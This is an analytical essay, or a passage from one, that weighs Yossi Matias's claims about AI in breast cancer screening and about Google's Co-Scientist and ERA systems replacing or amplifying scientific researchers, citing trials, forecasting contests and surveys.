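Matias also told CTech about research with Britain's National Health Service (NHS) in which AI acted as a second reader of mammograms. He said it "helps identify 25% of the cases missed by human experts". The figure comes from *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in *Nature Cancer* in March 2026. Google's system read 115,973 old mammograms from five NHS screening services, and the researchers checked its answers against what happened to the women over the next 39 months.

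The 25% is a share of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. The system flagged these 25% retrospectively, on the earlier images, so no woman got an earlier diagnosis. It missed the other 75%. Matias and Shetty (2026) were more careful in *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*, where they referred to interval cancers and to the AI's "potential" to detect them.

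The system still compared favourably with doctors, finding 54.1% of all the cancers that came to light during the follow-up, against 43.7% for the first human reader. It wrongly flagged slightly more of the women without cancer, 5.7% against the first reader's 4.8%. When the system ran at 12 screening sites, without affecting anyone's care, the new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset its threshold for raising an alarm.

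In Britain two people read each mammogram, and further experts can settle a disagreement. A companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the whole procedure on images from 50,000 women, with the AI in place of the second reader. According to *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*, the AI performed about as well as the human second reader, and some doctors distrusted its output. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* adds that the AI and the human disagreed more often than two humans did, which made more work for the third expert. Matias's sentence seems to merge the two papers, since the 25% figure comes from the AI reading alone. When the AI is the second reader, the other experts can overrule it and may reject some of its extra finds.

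Sweden's MASAI trial provides stronger evidence, though for another company's product, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara. About 106,000 women had either standard screening, with two radiologists, or screening supported by Transpara. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that Transpara sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. The rate of false alarms did not rise. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

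These percentages aren't comparable with the British 54.1%. The NHS researchers followed women for more than three years, so they counted many cancers that were probably small or absent at the time of the scan. The more important difference is that in Sweden the AI affected which women the doctors called back.

The trial also gives a rough idea of what Google's 25% might mean in practice. In studies of old scans, Transpara picked out about half of interval cancers. In the trial, interval cancers were only 12% less common with AI support, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the gap may come from the trial's design, which used the AI to save radiologists' time as well as to find more cancer. But the gap is still a good reason to expect that Google's system, too, would prevent far fewer missed cancers in a clinic than it finds on old scans.

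## Whether AI will replace researchers

Most of the medical tools Matias praises work alongside a doctor, and in 2023 he told Ynet that AI would not replace doctors. Interviewers now ask him whether it will replace scientists. He bases much of his answer on two systems his teams helped build, Co-Scientist and the Empirical Research Assistant (ERA).

### From disruption to "many more researchers"

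In 2023 Wullman suggested to Matias that AI would easily replace workers and might cause a wave of unemployment. Matias replied that such changes are very hard to predict and would "surprise us in both directions". He wanted people to take possible disruption very seriously, but he expected AI to bring "more opportunities for us than problems".

Two years later Matias was much surer, at least about researchers. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google Research Head Yossi Matias*, treated researchers as a test case for everyone else, because their work is unstructured and always concerns new problems. "We're going to need many more researchers in all disciplines," Matias told him. He argued that the world would need fewer only if it had already answered nearly all its questions. His example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He said that more people work on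 proteins now than before, and that they use AlphaFold's predictions to study "bigger questions".

Matias also told Kantrowitz that AI is "an amplifier of human ingenuity". Google has since adopted the phrase, and Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) applies it to the division's work in general. It is a good slogan, but it doesn't show that AI won't replace researchers, because it assumes that a person will supply the ingenuity.

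In 2026 Matias began to describe what researchers would do. In *The Googler Building AI for Scientific Discovery*, an interview he gave Business Insider at Google I/O in May, he predicted that every scientist, and even every student, will have a "virtual lab". He compared future scientists to the heads of research labs, managing teams of AI collaborators. The next month he told CTech that the researcher becomes "something like a facilitator", who still reads the most relevant papers closely but leaves a survey of 100,000 others to AI.

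CTech asked Matias whether a researcher would still need a PhD. He said education remains extremely important and more people would be able to take part in advanced research, but he did not answer directly. Asked what advantage decades of experience would still give, he said researchers would move on to problems "that systems cannot solve alone". He also said testing becomes more important when anyone can generate unlimited hypotheses.

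Matias could be right about what researchers will do and still be wrong about how many the world will need.

### Co-Scientist and the leukaemia drugs

Google launched three experimental tools for scientists on 19 May 2026. In *Gemini for Science*, Kohli and Matias present them as help with the main steps of the scientific method. Literature Insights summarises papers and can turn them into presentations or podcasts. Hypothesis Generation uses Co-Scientist, and Computational Discovery uses ERA together with AlphaEvolve, another Google system that improves code. Matias co-authored the papers on Co-Scientist and ERA, which *Nature* published the same day.

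*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents, each running on Gemini with its own instructions. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. One agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, and another criticises them as a peer reviewer would. A third runs a tournament of simulated debates between pairs of hypotheses, which gain or lose rating points as chess players do. Other agents group similar ideas, refine the leading ones and pass recurring criticisms on to the next round. The scientist can add feedback or a rival idea at any time.

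The ratings rise the longer the system runs, but AI assigns them, so they are weak evidence that the ideas get better. Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts to rank the output of four AI systems on 11 research problems, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 that random ranking would give.

Laboratory tests are more informative. The team asked Co-Scientist to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Cancer specialists picked five drugs from its 30 best suggestions, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. But some evidence already supported these three. One, binimetinib, had been tested in a clinical trial in patients with relapsed leukaemia, where it had little effect on its own.

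In a harder test, the system had to suggest drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved growth in one line of leukaemia cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while non-cancerous control cells needed 180, a promising gap because it suggests a dose that would harm the cancer and spare healthy tissue. But the other three leukaemia lines needed 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so in two of the four lines the drug was less effective against the cancer than against the control cells.

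Finding even one active drug among three new suggestions is a respectable result for an early test, though still far from a treatment, as Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge. People chose the disease, selected the candidates and ran the experiments, which is close to the division of labour Matias describes.

### ERA and what makes a problem scorable

ERA works on problems that Matias calls "scorable", meaning that a computer can measure how good a solution is. Forecasting hospital admissions is a clear example. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a contest where research teams predict COVID-19 admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. They give ranges as well as single numbers.

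Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of between 100 and 200 admissions. If the true number falls inside that range, the penalty is the width of the range, 100 points. If the true number is 230, the penalty grows by 10 points for each of the 30 admissions outside the range, to 400. The contest's score combines such penalties over ranges of different widths. Vague and overconfident forecasts therefore both score badly. Once the true numbers are known, identifying the best model requires no judgement.

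Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, explain how ERA uses such a score. A language model writes a program, and a computer runs and scores it. The system then chooses one of the programs written so far, and the language model rewrites it in the hope of a better score. ERA chooses the program $u$ with the highest value of

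$$\text{rank}(u) + c \cdot \frac{1}{|T|} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + V(u)}$$

Here $\text{rank}(u)$ is higher for programs with better scores, $|T|$ is the number of programs so far, and $V(u)$ counts how often the search has already worked on $u$ or its descendants. $N$ is the sum of those counts over all programs, and $c$, which the team set to 1, controls how much the search explores. The first term favours the best programs, and the second favours those the search has worked on less. ERA keeps earlier programs, so it can return to one when a promising line stops improving. Scores usually level off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

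People can also put research ideas into ERA's instructions, and ERA can combine existing methods. In one COVID-19 test, 14 of its strategies beat the CDC's ensemble, which merges the contestants' forecasts. Ten of the 14 combined models that other teams had entered.

For their main COVID-19 result, Aygün and colleagues tested ERA retrospectively on the 2024–25 season. ERA built a model for each forecasting period, using the previous six weeks to choose the best version. Its average penalty was 26, about 11% lower than the ensemble's 29.

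*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) showed that this comparison was unfair. States often correct their hospital figures weeks later, and ERA had the corrected figures while the contestants had worked from the first, unreliable ones. ERA's penalty was 31% lower than the ensemble's where the latest figure had changed by more than a quarter, but the two were level where it had barely changed. Bracher and Funk concluded that almost all of ERA's advantage came from the corrected data. Aygün and colleagues had mentioned that they ignored such differences, but had not said how much the differences affected the results.

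ERA then passed a fairer test in the 2025–26 season, when Google used a substantially revised version of the method to submit forecasts in real time. Bracher and Funk report that it topped the leaderboards for COVID-19, flu and RSV, a common respiratory virus. Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, make the slightly weaker claim that its forecasts consistently ranked at or near the top.

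This episode supports Matias's point about validation better than any of his own examples. The test was flawed, though the scoring was correct, and it took two specialists who knew how hospital data change to show that the flaw explained the result.

Modelling groups have continued to forecast flu since ERA's success. In November 2026, 36 groups contributed 46 flu forecasts, according to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026).

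### More research, but not necessarily more researchers

Matias is surely right that science has plenty of unanswered questions. These create demand for research if somebody will pay for it, but demand for human researchers only if people can still do part of the work better or more cheaply than AI.

Matias's prediction of "many more researchers" can come true only if the number of projects grows faster than the human time per project falls. If AI lets a field run three times as many projects and each takes half as much human time as before, the field needs 1.5 times as many researchers. If each takes a tenth as much, the field needs less than a third as many. Matias doesn't estimate how much the number of projects will grow or how much human time each will take.

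AlphaFold is a less helpful precedent than it looks. Even if more people do work on proteins now, the field may have grown for other reasons. AlphaFold also automated only one task, which left its users plenty of other work. Co-Scientist and ERA cover much more of a researcher's job, including generating hypotheses, which CTech's interviewer had thought only humans could do. Kohli and Matias write that the new era of discovery will come from general agents and not from "narrow, specialized models". AlphaFold is such a model. If Kohli and Matias are right, scientists who move on to the next question may find an AI system already working on it.

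The "virtual lab" raises a similar problem. In traditional labs, students and junior scientists do most of the daily work and learn from it. Matias expects AI to let them become lab leaders sooner. But if AI does the work of a team, an established scientist might hire fewer of them. The outcome depends on whether universities and companies pay for many more small labs, which Matias doesn't discuss.

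Kantrowitz found Matias's view worth considering but remarked that the head of Google Research "has incentive to say that". Google wants scientists to use its tools, and scientists are more likely to welcome an assistant than a replacement. Matias could still be right, but this incentive is a good reason to want numbers from him, and he offers none on research hiring in these interviews. Kantrowitz also noted that some companies already planned to use AI to reduce hiring, though he had seen no mass job losses by October 2025.

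The best recent evidence on how scientists use AI is partly Google's own. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) studied 15 million Gemini interactions and surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. Matias's boss, James Manyika, is a co-author. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of this time into more research. Matias would predict this. But the scientists surveyed already have research jobs, so their answers don't show how many others a lab will hire.

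The survey gives less support to his claim that researchers will ask bigger questions, because the scientists reported a shift towards safer ones. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that AI helps individual scientists while narrowing what science as a whole studies. Matias could answer that the newest tools will reverse this by connecting distant fields, and the scientists in the survey did report more interdisciplinary insights, but for now his claim about bigger questions remains a hope.

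### Who sets the questions

Matias responds to the worry about replacement by saying that people will define the questions and make sure the answers are right. Some evidence supports the first claim. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model Sonnet 5.5 had to discover the law governing a system with three variables. When it took measurements at three or more points across the relevant range, it found the law in all 10 trials. It was weak at choosing measurements that would expose the flaw in its first theory.

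That paper's remedy is to spread early measurements across the gaps and then focus on whatever looks odd. An AI system could easily follow that rule, so this human advantage may not last.

Researchers at Imperial College London found a related weakness in Co-Scientist, which struggled with questions that had no precedent in the literature. In two days, it proposed how certain genetic elements that spread antibiotic resistance move between species of bacteria, matching a discovery the team had not yet published. But Buntz (2025), in *Google on how AI will extend researchers*, points out that the system had access to an earlier paper by the team that contained clues.

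Human experts are not always better than AI at choosing what to try. In a liver fibrosis study that Buntz describes, Co-Scientist suggested three drugs and the Stanford researcher Gary Peltz added two of his own. Two of the AI's drugs worked in lab-grown miniature human livers, and neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are far too few to show who chooses better, but the result doesn't suggest that forming hypotheses will remain a human job.

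In machine learning, AI can already take over more of the research process. The system in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) needs a person to name a subfield. It then comes up with research directions, runs experiments on a computer, writes a paper and reviews it. Naming a subfield is much less than Matias seems to mean by defining the scientific question.

A recent proof also challenges his June claim that systems cannot solve the harder problems alone. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. Alpöge worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI, and guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and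 Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Claude did not work alone, as Matias can point out, but the Riemann hypothesis was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and by Alpöge's own account the AI was far ahead near the end. Nobody had to think of the question, since it was 167 years old. A computer checked the steps, so people mainly had to verify that the formal statement expressed the hypothesis. In mathematics, at least, both jobs that Matias reserves for humans can become quite small.

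### Who checks the answers

Most sciences have nothing like Lean. Buntz reports an example from Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Co-Scientist at Google. To study ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, researchers turn patients' cells into motor neurons, which takes about three months. Ageing or stressing the neurons takes another eight to twelve weeks. Co-Scientist can produce thousands of suggestions in the meantime, and no lab could test them all.

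Many scientists already have this problem. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, also reports that AI helps less at the laboratory bench. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

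Matias is right that testing becomes more important as hypotheses become easier to generate, and for now this probably means more work for people. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery is still limited by tasks that AI "may not yet be very good at". That may change, because Google is trying to automate some of those tasks too.

Google Research (2026) published a post in October on "building blocks for autonomous wet labs", which would let AI agents carry out biological experiments. Gottweis and colleagues, Matias among them, hope eventually to connect Co-Scientist to automated laboratories, so that one system could form hypotheses, test them and learn from the results. A robot could then look after the motor neurons, which would still take three months to grow.
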